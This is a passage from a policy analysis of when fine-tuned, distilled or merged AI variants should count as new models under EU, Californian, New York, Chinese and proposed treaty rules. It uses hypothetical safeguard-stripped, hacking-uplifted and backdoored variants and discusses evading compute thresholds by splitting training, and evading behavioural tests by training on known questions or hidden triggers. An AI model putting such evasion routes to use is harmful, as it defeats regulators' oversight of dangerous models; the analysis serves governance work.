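Variant D is new under SB 1047. It is not new under the EU's ordinary criterion, but it would be if the parent's compute were unknown. The EU answer also depends on who did the training, because the Commission would not count the variant as a new model if the parent's own provider had trained it in the same way. Under MIRI's draft, the training run is illegal whoever does it, and states would assume that the people behind it were trying to build superintelligence.

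Variant B is under every line, and Variants A and C are far smaller still. Only MIRI's reporting line comes close to Variant B. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, about twice the speed in the Commission's examples, its training would take between four and five days on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft lets people keep outside monitored facilities. (The draft also limits such a cluster's memory, so a model this large might not fit.)

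Lowering the threshold would not help much. To catch Variant C, the backdoored one, an agreement would need a threshold below 1.5×10^18 FLOP, which one chip can perform in less than an hour. That would also catch almost every company that tunes a model to its house style. Endal and colleagues make the same criticism of the Commission's criterion, saying it may miss changes that take little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. They report that people raised this in the consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged it. A compute threshold can identify variants like D, but it cannot separate Variants A, B and C from harmless fine-tunes of the same size.

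### A company well over the line

The Commission wrote in July 2025 that few modifications might meet its criterion at the time, and that the rule was mainly for the future. A clear case came in March 2026, when Cursor, an AI coding tool since renamed Grok Build, released Composer 2. The model had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Composer 2. Cursor first continued the pre-training of Kimi K2.5 on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the model's parameters. Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote in a post, which Dataconomy reproduced, that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor added about three times the base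 model's compute, or about nine times the Commission's threshold.

For the next version, Composer 2.5, the share of compute used for additional training rose to 85%, according to Cursor's product page, *Composer*. That is about 5.7 times the compute used to train the parent model, or 17 times the threshold.

These are the company's own round figures, and Cursor may have included computing that the Commission would leave out, such as training the auxiliary models that score answers. But Cursor would still be over the one-third threshold even if only a seventh of its training for Composer 2 counted.

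It is less certain that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. Cursor describes it as specialising entirely in coding, and the Commission excludes models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. But the Commission counts code as text, and a model that plans projects, searches the web and answers questions about software is broader than the chess program the Commission gives as an example of a narrow model. If Composer 2 is general-purpose and on the EU market, Cursor is its provider under the criterion.

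The Composer 2 case supports the compute view in one respect. Robinson attributed the large difference between Composer 2's test results and the base model's to the split in compute. When someone else has done three-quarters of the training, it would be odd to rely on Moonshot's description of the model. Total compute may also matter, because Composer 2 has passed 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5×10^24. This is quite possible, since Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, at about 4×10^24.

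### Many small changes

A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that, for compute thresholds in general, developers can use techniques that make a model more capable while saving on training compute, and so may avoid the extra duties that apply above the threshold.

Modifiers can also stay under the threshold by dividing the training among themselves, as SB 1047 would have let unrelated companies do. Suppose a second company takes Variant D and adds another 4.2×10^25 FLOP. Together the two companies have added 56% of the parent's original compute, but each has added less than a third. The Commission's guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and don't specify whether to add up successive modifications.

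They also leave it unclear what the second company should compare its training with. If Variant D is now the "original model", the baseline includes D's extra training, and a third of that is 6.4×10^25. Each modifier would then raise the threshold for the next. If three modifiers in a row each added just under a third of the running total, the final total would be nearly 2.4 times the parent's compute. Most of the training would have happened since the last declaration, and nobody would have had to make a new one.

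An authority should find it easier to deal with training divided up within one company, since it can treat everything the company has done to a model as one modification. It would need to do this because some companies no longer train in separate steps. Cursor says it has trained Composer on users' real interactions and released improved versions several times a day. No single day's update would come near a third of the compute used to train the parent model.

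When different companies fine-tune a model in turn, an agreement could require a running total, for each variant, of the training added since its last declared ancestor. The company that took the total past the threshold, which is the second company in the example, would have to declare its variant.

This approach has two difficulties. Each modifier would need to know what everyone before it had done, so the problem that led the Commission to write a fallback would recur at every step. The duty could also fall on the wrong person. If the total were just below the threshold, a hobbyist who fine-tuned the model for an afternoon could push the total over it and become responsible for a frontier model.

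A minimum size for each step would fix the hobbyist's problem. If only steps above 10^22 FLOP counted, for instance, fine-tunes like Variants A, B and C would never trigger a declaration. Somebody could still try to split a large job into pieces below the minimum, but they would need 5,000 pieces to reach a third of the hypothetical parent model's compute.

MIRI's ban is much easier to approach this way, because ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP add up to almost 10^23. Under MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, sixteen H100s could do that in about ten weeks. The draft doesn't clearly say that separate runs add up, but its definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training", so inspectors who found out about a planned series could argue that it is a single run.

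Added training is easier to track for closed models, because a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service sees every job and could keep a total for each customer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists a related option, in which the original developer would have to prevent fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute. Nobody could enforce that limit on weights that strangers have already downloaded.

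### Distillation

Distillation gets around the count in a different way. A student model that starts from random numbers and learns from the outputs of an older model (the teacher) is new by any definition, but it can stay below the threshold at which special duties begin.

Suppose a company uses the invented parent to write two trillion tokens of text, then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on that text. Training the student takes about 2.4×10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 10^24, since each token needs one forward pass through the parent. The European Commission would count both when deciding whether the student is a systemic-risk model, but it would exclude the compute for generating the text if the text was publicly available. It would not count the 1.5×10^26 FLOP used to train the parent. The student's total is about an eighth of the 10^25 threshold, so its maker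 would not have to notify anyone on grounds of compute.

The company could do even better by starting from someone else's small open-weight model. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8×10^24 FLOP, and the added training would be only 13% of that. By the indicative criterion, the result would not even be a new model, although it might have gained some of the declared parent's most worrying skills.

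There is a fair reason to leave the teacher out, since a huge teacher model's compute is a poor guide to a tiny student model that learned from it only how to summarise emails. But the academics Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, whose work Endal and colleagues discuss, count distillation among the modifications that substantially change a model.

MIRI's draft is stricter here, even without counting the teacher. Training the student from scratch would fall in the monitored band, where inspectors could refuse the run or the approved list could omit distillation. Training it from existing open weights would be a post-training run of more than 10^23 FLOP, which the draft bans.

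### Merging

Merging exposes a different weakness in this view, because the merge itself takes almost no compute. Averaging the weights of two models needs only a few operations per weight. Even for a trillion weights, that is about 10^13 FLOP, which is less than a second of arithmetic for one H100.

Suppose a company merges Variant D with another variant of the same parent, one with 2×10^25 FLOP of added training. If only the merging counts as the modification, the company has added almost no training. If the training behind both variants counts, the merged model has 6.2×10^25 FLOP of added training, or 41% of the parent's compute, and exceeds the threshold.

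The Commission's annex points towards counting the earlier training, because a model's cumulative compute includes the training behind any weights it builds on. But this applies to a model's total, and section 3.2 doesn't explain how to apply it to a modification. Adding the two variants' totals would also count the parent's training twice, giving 3.6×10^26 FLOP instead of the 2.1×10^26 actually used. To avoid this, an authority would need to know that the variants had a common parent.

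MIRI's draft may not cover merging. Simply averaging models' weights doesn't optimise anything by search or learning, so it is probably not a training run. A company that tried thousands of mixtures and kept the best would be searching, so the draft would cover the process, but the compute used might still be too little to require reporting.

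## The view that changed behaviour or risk makes a variant new

Another answer is to judge a variant by how it behaves, regardless of how much training went into it. A declaration describes to an authority what a model can do and what it will do when asked. On this view, a variant needs its own declaration when a change makes that description wrong, even if the change took only a few hours on one chip.

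On this view, Variant A counts as new because its safeguards were removed, even though its added training was only a ten-millionth of the parent's. If inspectors had tested the parent and recorded that it refused 98% of requests for help with weapons, that record would be badly misleading about Variant A. The same reasoning can also make a second declaration unnecessary. If a company uses a lot of compute on a variant that behaves much like its parent, declaring it would give the authority almost no new information.

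This view avoids some of the accounting problems of a compute threshold. Inspectors who compare a merged model with its parent don't have to decide whose training to count. If five companies have fine-tuned a model in turn, inspectors can compare the latest version directly with the last declared one. But they need a way to measure how much behaviour has changed, and somebody has to decide how much change makes a variant a new system.

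### Comparing ability profiles

The most detailed proposal comes from Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. They accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They offer a way to measure the change in behaviour, which an authority could weigh alongside other factors.

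Their preferred method compares two models' abilities in four broad domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The scoring method comes from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). A language model uses written rubrics to rate more than 16,000 existing test questions on how much of each ability they demand. The tested model's level in a domain is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When scoring a domain at a given level, evaluators discard questions that demand more than that level of any other ability, so that a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning because a question was hard to read.

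Burden and colleagues suggest tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. They concede that nobody could recruit enough people to check the top of the scale directly.

Each model ends up with four numbers, and there are two simple ways to measure the distance between two sets of them:

L1 distance = sum over the domains of |variant's level − parent's level|

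L∞ distance = largest single |variant's level − parent's level|

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it adds up over successive changes. If one company raises a model's reasoning by 0.3 and the next raises its comprehension by 0.3, the L1 distance from the original is 0.6, but the L∞ distance is still 0.3. (The L1 distances stop adding up if a later change reverses an earlier one, which seems right, since the model has then moved back towards its parent.)

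### The invented variants, measured this way

All the numbers in this table are made up to show how the measures work. The last two rows are not part of the ability profile.

| | Parent | Variant A (safeguard-stripped) | Variant B (uplift-tuned) | Variant C (backdoored) | Variant D (heavily retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.60 | 4.57 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
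| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 4.10 | 4.08 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.50 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.50 | 4.45 | 4.65 | 4.50 | 5.10 |
| L1 distance from parent | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.50 |
| L∞ distance from parent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 3% | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| Hacking exercises solved | 20% | 20% | 55% | 20% | 30% |

With an L1 threshold of 1, only Variant D counts as new. Variant A refuses far less often than before, but its profile has moved by only 0.1 in total, all of it downwards. A threshold below 0.1 would count A as new, but would probably also include many house-style fine-tunes and some models whose test scores had changed only by chance. L∞ is no better, because none of the four domains measures whether a model refuses.

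Variant B is a similar case, since it has become much better at hacking but only slightly better at anything the profile measures. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this consequence, saying that profiles suit an authority that wants to count a model as distinct when it changes across many tasks, not when it merely improves at a few. The AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of things they can do, so a broad measure fits the question they had to answer. It fits an agreement about dangerous models less well, since the parties may care about only a few specific tasks.

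They do see the problem with Variant A, noting that a model's propensities (its tendencies, such as refusing), and therefore its risk, may change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the ability profile but leave this to future work. So far, then, the best-developed version of the behavioural view measures only abilities.

### Comparing individual answers

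Two models can have the same ability profile and still get different questions wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues' other measure picks this up. It is called CAPA, for chance adjusted probability agreement, and it compares two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one question, evaluators multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all the questions. The chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

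chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means perfect disagreement.

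If evaluators can see only the chosen answers, they treat each choice as having a probability of 1. Suppose a parent and its variant each get 80% of four-option questions right. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.65. If the two models give the same answer to 95% of the questions, CAPA is (0.95 − 0.65) ÷ 0.35, or about 0.86.

When CAPA is calculated from full probabilities, an exact copy of a model can score well below 1. For example, a model that gives the right option 80% on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly has an observed agreement with itself of about 0.65. The agreement expected by chance is also about 0.65, so its CAPA is zero. Real models would score above zero because they are surer of some answers than others. But an authority would still need to compare a variant's score with the parent's score against itself, because a fixed cut-off just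 below 1 could make an unaltered copy count as new.

CAPA depends heavily on which questions evaluators choose. On general knowledge questions, Variant A would agree with its parent almost perfectly. But evaluators could instead give both models a set of harmful requests and record whether each model helps or declines. If the parent declines 98% of them and Variant A declines 3%, the two can agree on at most 5% of the requests, and CAPA is about 0, which makes them no more alike by that measure than two unrelated models.

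Pacchiardi and colleagues allow for small sets of questions on topics that matter to the regulator. They still prefer profiles, because a narrow set measures little of a model's overall behaviour and a set broad enough to cover everything would be impractical. An agreement could reasonably use a profile to detect large general changes and a few narrow tests to check refusals and dangerous skills.

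### Stand-ins for behaviour

Reporting would be easier if modifiers could use information they already have instead of running tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues list as candidates the money spent, the compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as how far the weights moved. To test whether any of these predicts behaviour, they propose experiments in which researchers apply one method, such as fine-tuning with a small adapter, in different amounts to several models and measure how far each model's profile moves. If one of these measures predicts the movement well, the authority can set a threshold for it that corresponds to a threshold for behaviour.

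On this view, the Commission's one-third criterion is an untested proxy for behaviour. The experiments might not produce a single number, because the same amount of compute can have very different effects. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. They suggest that a regulator start with the few methods people use most.

### Changes planned in advance

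The AI Act already treats a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, as new if it undergoes a "substantial modification". This rule doesn't cover general-purpose models. A substantial modification is a change, made after the system goes on the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The definition doesn't mention compute. A substantially modified system must go through another assessment.

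As an exception, changes to systems that keep learning while in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and described them in its technical documents.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think that little of the definition applies to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. The part about planned changes is more promising, because a provider could state what kinds of fine-tuning its assessment covers, and how much. To do this rigorously, the provider would need to know the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for working this out and doubt that one will appear soon. Their view is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidance, which implies that providers can foresee the effects of outside changes that use less than a third of the original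 compute.

Variant A may be easier to plan for than most changes, since a provider can remove the safeguards from its own model and test the result. But the exception should depend on that testing. If a provider could claim the exception just by writing that it foresaw the removal of safeguards, the most predictable misuse of a model would never need a declaration.

### Change for the worse

An L1 distance measures the size of a change but not whether it is an increase or a decrease. If somebody compressed the invented parent so crudely that it lost 0.4 in every domain, the result would be 1.6 away from the parent and would count as new under a threshold of 1, although it would probably be less dangerous.

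A model fails the EU code of practice's test for "similarly safe or safer" models, in Appendix 2.2, only if something about it could add to the risk. The crudely compressed model should pass, and Variant A would still fail, even though its scores are slightly lower than the parent's. For an agreement concerned more with danger than novelty, this seems a better starting point than distance from the parent. However, a company that signs the code applies the test to its own models. Negotiators would have to turn the test into a rule about declarations and decide who checks the answer.

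### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

Two American states have written a version of this view into law. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report is a public notice rather than a declaration to an authority, but the same question about variants arises.

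The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they must apply the phrase without a written criterion. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend yearly updates to the definitions of some of the law's terms, including "frontier model" but not "substantially modified".

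Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If the invented company itself released Variant A, the variant would therefore be a frontier model, and the company would have to decide whether the loss of safeguards was a substantial modification. The company would not need to publish a report if it shared the variant mainly for others to evaluate, because that doesn't count as deployment.

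SB 53 is less clear about variants made by outsiders. Its duties fall on a "frontier developer", someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. The maker of Variant A used about 1.5×10^19 and is probably not a frontier developer. The maker of Variant D added 4.2×10^25, which is below the threshold on its own but above it when added to the parent's 1.5×10^26. Whether D's maker is a frontier developer depends on whether it has "used" the compute that someone else used to train the parent. *More on SB 53*, a blog post about the law, lists third-party modifications among the points that need clarifying.

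New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote it, uses the same phrase about substantially modified versions as California's law and counts compute the same way. It is slightly stricter about frameworks, which must describe "in detail" how a large developer handles each topic. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act also gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office might be able to set a common meaning for "substantially modified", which California has not done.

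### Google's test and the Deep Think dispute

In September 2025, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* committed the company to assess risk again whenever a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

A dispute about this wording began on 12 February 2026, when Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher was writing for, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that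 these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series". Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this model since the update, which would mean that people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Gallagher's complaint rested on Google's framework, not on SB 53's phrase, but a dispute under the phrase might look much the same. If Google was right about the weights, the higher score came from the system around the model, for instance from letting it reason for longer, which Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count as a change to the model. If Gallagher was right, the model was new by almost any behavioural test. An outsider who could see only the scores could not tell who was right.

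In April, Google revised the criterion in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A later version now counts as substantially modified, and may need another full assessment, if it has either meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes that this increase could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

Variant B might meet both conditions, if Google's tests covered hacking. Variant A meets neither, because it hasn't gained any abilities. This is odd, since Google lists safety fine-tuning among the measures that can make a model's risk acceptable. Removing that training could undermine the case for releasing the model and still not count as a substantial modification. Google is unlikely to release such a version itself, so the gap may matter little within the company, but it would matter a lot if an agreement applied the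 same wording to other people's variants.

### Limits set by perplexity

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

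perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

The proposal was about the most capable models in general, and nobody offered it as a way to decide which variants are new. It would work badly as a test for Variant A, because removing refusals teaches a model almost nothing about ordinary text. If the parent's perplexity was 6.00, Variant A's might be 6.05, which would make it look slightly less capable.

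Measuring perplexity on dangerous text would not help much, because the decision to help or refuse can depend on a single token and perplexity averages over all of them. Suppose the evaluators use a harmful question followed by a helpful answer of 500 tokens. The parent gives the answer's first token a probability of 1 in 10,000, because it is much more likely to refuse, and Variant A gives it 1 in 2. If they predict the other 499 tokens equally well, their average log loss per token differs by ln(5,000) ÷ 500, or about 0.017, and the parent's perplexity is less than 2% higher.

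Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Those criticisms also apply to Variant B, which could become much better at hacking without predicting text any better if its maker rewarded it for solving hacking exercises.

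Perplexity limits would also let Variant A keep a clearance that its parent received because of the parent's safeguards. The two models would have nearly the same perplexity, so an authority that looked only at perplexity would have no reason to examine the variant.

### What testing would cost

The usual objection to a behavioural rule is that testing is expensive. Pacchiardi and colleagues say it may be "moderately burdensome" unless good stand-ins are found. Running a set of test questions takes little compute. If the invented parent wrote 2,000 tokens in answer to each of 16,000 questions, it would use about 1.6×10^19 FLOP, roughly what it took to make Variant A. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the test could need several times as much chip time. Expert assessments of biological or cyber risk cost far more, and few hobbyists could arrange one.

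Testing in stages would reduce the burden. Google uses quick automated tests to help decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, and an agreement could do the same for variants. A new declaration could also be short. A recital of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, for example by supplementing the existing documents with information about the changes. The maker of Variant A could file a page that named the parent, reported the loss of refusals and relied on the parent's file for the rest.

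Timing is harder to fix, because nobody can test a variant until its training is finished. Testing at that point may be acceptable for a rule about release, but it is too late for a rule meant to stop a dangerous variant from existing.

### Who chooses the tests and the threshold

A rule based on behaviour works only if tests can detect the changes it covers. Someone who knows the test questions can train a variant to answer them as its parent would. An authority could make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. It would have to keep some questions about dangerous skills secret anyway, because publishing them would be hazardous. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger.

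The threshold is a matter of policy, and Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set one. They say the choice may need data they didn't have on how many altered models would count as new at each possible threshold. California has left the choice to the companies. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this general approach, arguing that companies have much of the expertise and governments can check their claims. They also say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

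Critics doubt that the checking will happen. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving out risk ratings it had promised in its own framework. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said in Nolan and Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that companies are free to choose the rules and only have to follow them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

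Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" in an earlier dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. Neither dispute was about whether a model had been "substantially modified", but a company could also call a vague definition of that phrase ambiguous.

Companies also have a reason to set the threshold high, because a finding that a model has changed substantially means more work and perhaps a delayed release. Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an independent expert board writes the standards and a government regulator oversees the board. States in an AI agreement would have a similar conflict of interest over their own companies' models. They could reduce it by having a joint technical body set the tests and thresholds before anyone knew which variants would exceed them.

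## The view that every variant needs its own entry

If an agreement sets a threshold, whether for compute or behaviour, somebody has to judge which side of it each variant falls on. An agreement could avoid that judgement by putting every variant on a register. In the strict form of this view, each variant needs a full declaration, like its parent model's. In a milder form, it needs only a short entry recording which declared model it came from and what its maker changed.

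### The case for a complete register

A compute threshold low enough to catch Variants A and C would also catch almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, and ordinary behavioural tests would probably miss C. If small changes can be dangerous and there is no reliable way to tell which ones are, it seems safest to require an entry for every variant.

A complete register would also make breaches easier to prove. Suppose inspectors find weights on a company's servers that match no entry on the register. If every variant needs an entry, the missing entry is enough to prove a breach. If only some variants need one, the company can reply that this variant was below the threshold, and the inspectors must reconstruct its training or test it to show otherwise.

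The register would also be useful after an accident. If somebody discovered the hidden trigger in Variant C, an inspector could look up the models others had since made from C and warn their owners.

All of this depends on most people filing. If nine in ten hobbyists never filed, unlisted variants would be common, and a missing entry would be weak evidence that the variant's maker had something to hide. The authority would then have to pursue large numbers of harmless people or give up much of the advantage.

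### A voluntary register of modifications

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a similar but voluntary system for the EU. Providers of general-purpose models would deposit reference copies of their unmodified weights in a repository. A second register would record the core features of modified models.

Hacker and Holweg are mainly concerned with who should pay when a modified model causes harm. If a company's fine-tuned chatbot defames someone, an investigator could give the same prompts to a reference copy of the original model. If the original rarely or never gives the defamatory answer, the modification is at fault. To encourage deposits, they suggest a new law under which courts would presume a fault in the original model if its provider had not deposited a reference copy. The provider could rebut this with documents or by showing evidence confidentially to a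 neutral third party.

The proposal includes no similar pressure on modifiers, who would join the second register to show that they act responsibly and to learn from others. Someone who removed a model's safeguards to misuse it would have no reason to join.

An agreement could adopt the idea of reference copies, which would let inspectors compare a variant directly with its parent. Storage would be manageable, at gigabytes to terabytes per model. But storing the most capable closed models in one place would create an obvious target for thieves.

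Hacker and Holweg also recommend that anyone who modifies a model, even slightly, should have to think through the consequences and document the modification, though they wouldn't have to test the model before release. An agreement could adapt this by requiring every modifier to keep a record and hand it over on request, which would spare the authority from processing entries it would never read. But inspectors couldn't request a record from someone they didn't know about.

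### China's filing rules

China has the closest thing to a working example. Since August 2023, companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China have had to file (备案) or register (登记) it with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, official guidance from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), confirms that registration is lighter than filing. Registration is for services that directly call a model somebody has already filed, and it requires no safety assessment report. The guidance does not mention fine-tuning. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a compliance guide by the Chinese practitioners 崔, 范 and colleagues, says that a company must make a full filing if it fine-tunes a filed model and offers the result as a public service of this kind. The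 guide gives no minimum amount of fine-tuning, and it lists relying on registration after changing a model as a common mistake.

A small company that fine-tunes a filed model to its house style could therefore face the same procedure as a company that trained a model from scratch. The procedure requires a safety assessment, test questions and a list of blocked keywords, which the guide recommends should contain at least 10,000 words. The provincial office tests the service, and then experts at the national regulator review it. Qian writes in *China's AI Landscape* that review usually takes two to five months for newly developed models, including fine-tuned ones, and two to three months for services that use an existing model unchanged.

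On paper, this is close to the strict form of the view for outsiders who fine-tune, but it works differently for the leading developers. Qian examined more than 6,000 Chinese records and found that they track families of models, not individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share one entry. Under the guide, a company that makes a major change after filing and doesn't report it has made a false filing, but Qian found that the records mostly don't show version updates.

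A small company can therefore need a new filing for a light fine-tune of a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek can list its own next model under its existing filing. An agreement about the most capable models should do the opposite. The EU's rule for a provider's own changes creates a similar imbalance, but the EU at least requires the provider to keep its file up to date.

One model can also have several entries. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE, which has one filing in the related algorithm registry for its consumer app and website and another for its products for businesses.

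China's rules differ most from an AI agreement in that they cover only public services. Someone who made Variant A and kept it on a private computer would not have to file anything. Qian notes that companies' internal models and military research also fall outside the system, which exists to monitor AI's effects on public discourse and social stability.

The guide reports that even among public services, officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without the required filing or registration, and gave them a deadline. Local governments also reward companies that file. Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) per company, and Qian suspects that such payments inflate the number of entries in some places.

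The totals are still small. Companies had completed 796 filings and 481 registrations by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the regulator announced another 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April. That brings the totals to 868 filings and 530 registrations.

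### How many entries there would be

The main objection to a complete register is that it would be enormous. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses two million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Many are unrelated to the most capable language models, and an agreement would need entries only for variants of declared models. But a single model can have many variants. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives across five generations when the researchers collected their data.

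More popular models probably have far more variants. Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), which reviews earlier research on the site, also cites a study that found exponential growth in the number of models there.

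If an agreement covered fifty open-weight parents and each had as many derivatives as Granite 3.1, there would be 7,300 entries. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that China completed 446 filings in 2025. At that rate, 7,300 full declarations would take more than sixteen years. If each variant needed only a short entry that an official could check in ten minutes, the work would take about 1,200 hours, which one person could do in a year. The real number of variants could be many times higher, but the comparison suggests that workload is a much stronger objection to full declarations than to short entries.

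These counts leave out unpublished variants, including those that customers make through a developer's fine-tuning service and those that developers make for themselves. Cursor, for example, has released updates to Composer several times a day. At three a day, the company would need more than 1,000 entries a year for that one product, before counting any versions it tested and dropped.

A strict rule would also have to define "version". One training run passes through thousands of slightly different sets of weights, and nobody would want an entry for each. (MIRI's draft avoids this problem by regulating training runs.) The rule could apply when someone keeps a set of weights after a run ends, or when someone first uses it for something other than training. Either test would be workable, but would bring back some of the judgement the strict rule was meant to avoid.

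The entries people write voluntarily often contain little information. *When Models Meet Users* cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, of which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. For a variant like B, an inspector may most want to know about the training data.

An authority couldn't just copy the website's existing records either. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), researchers recruited four people to collect information missing from the site's data and model descriptions, including whether each model derived from another.

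### A short entry that names the parent

The EU has already accepted the principle behind a short entry, since recital 109 of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification. Under paragraph 68 of the European Commission's guidelines, the modifier's technical documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data used in the modification.

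But this relief applies only to modifiers who have become providers. The makers of A, B and C normally would not become providers under the one-third criterion, so they would file nothing. To require entries for small variants, an agreement would have to keep the short form and drop the threshold.

It is also unclear how much the recital helps with the most capable models. Paragraph 68 explains the limit only for documentation and copyright. Paragraph 71 adds that if the parent poses systemic risk, the modifier must meet the obligations for providers of such models, but does not repeat the limit.

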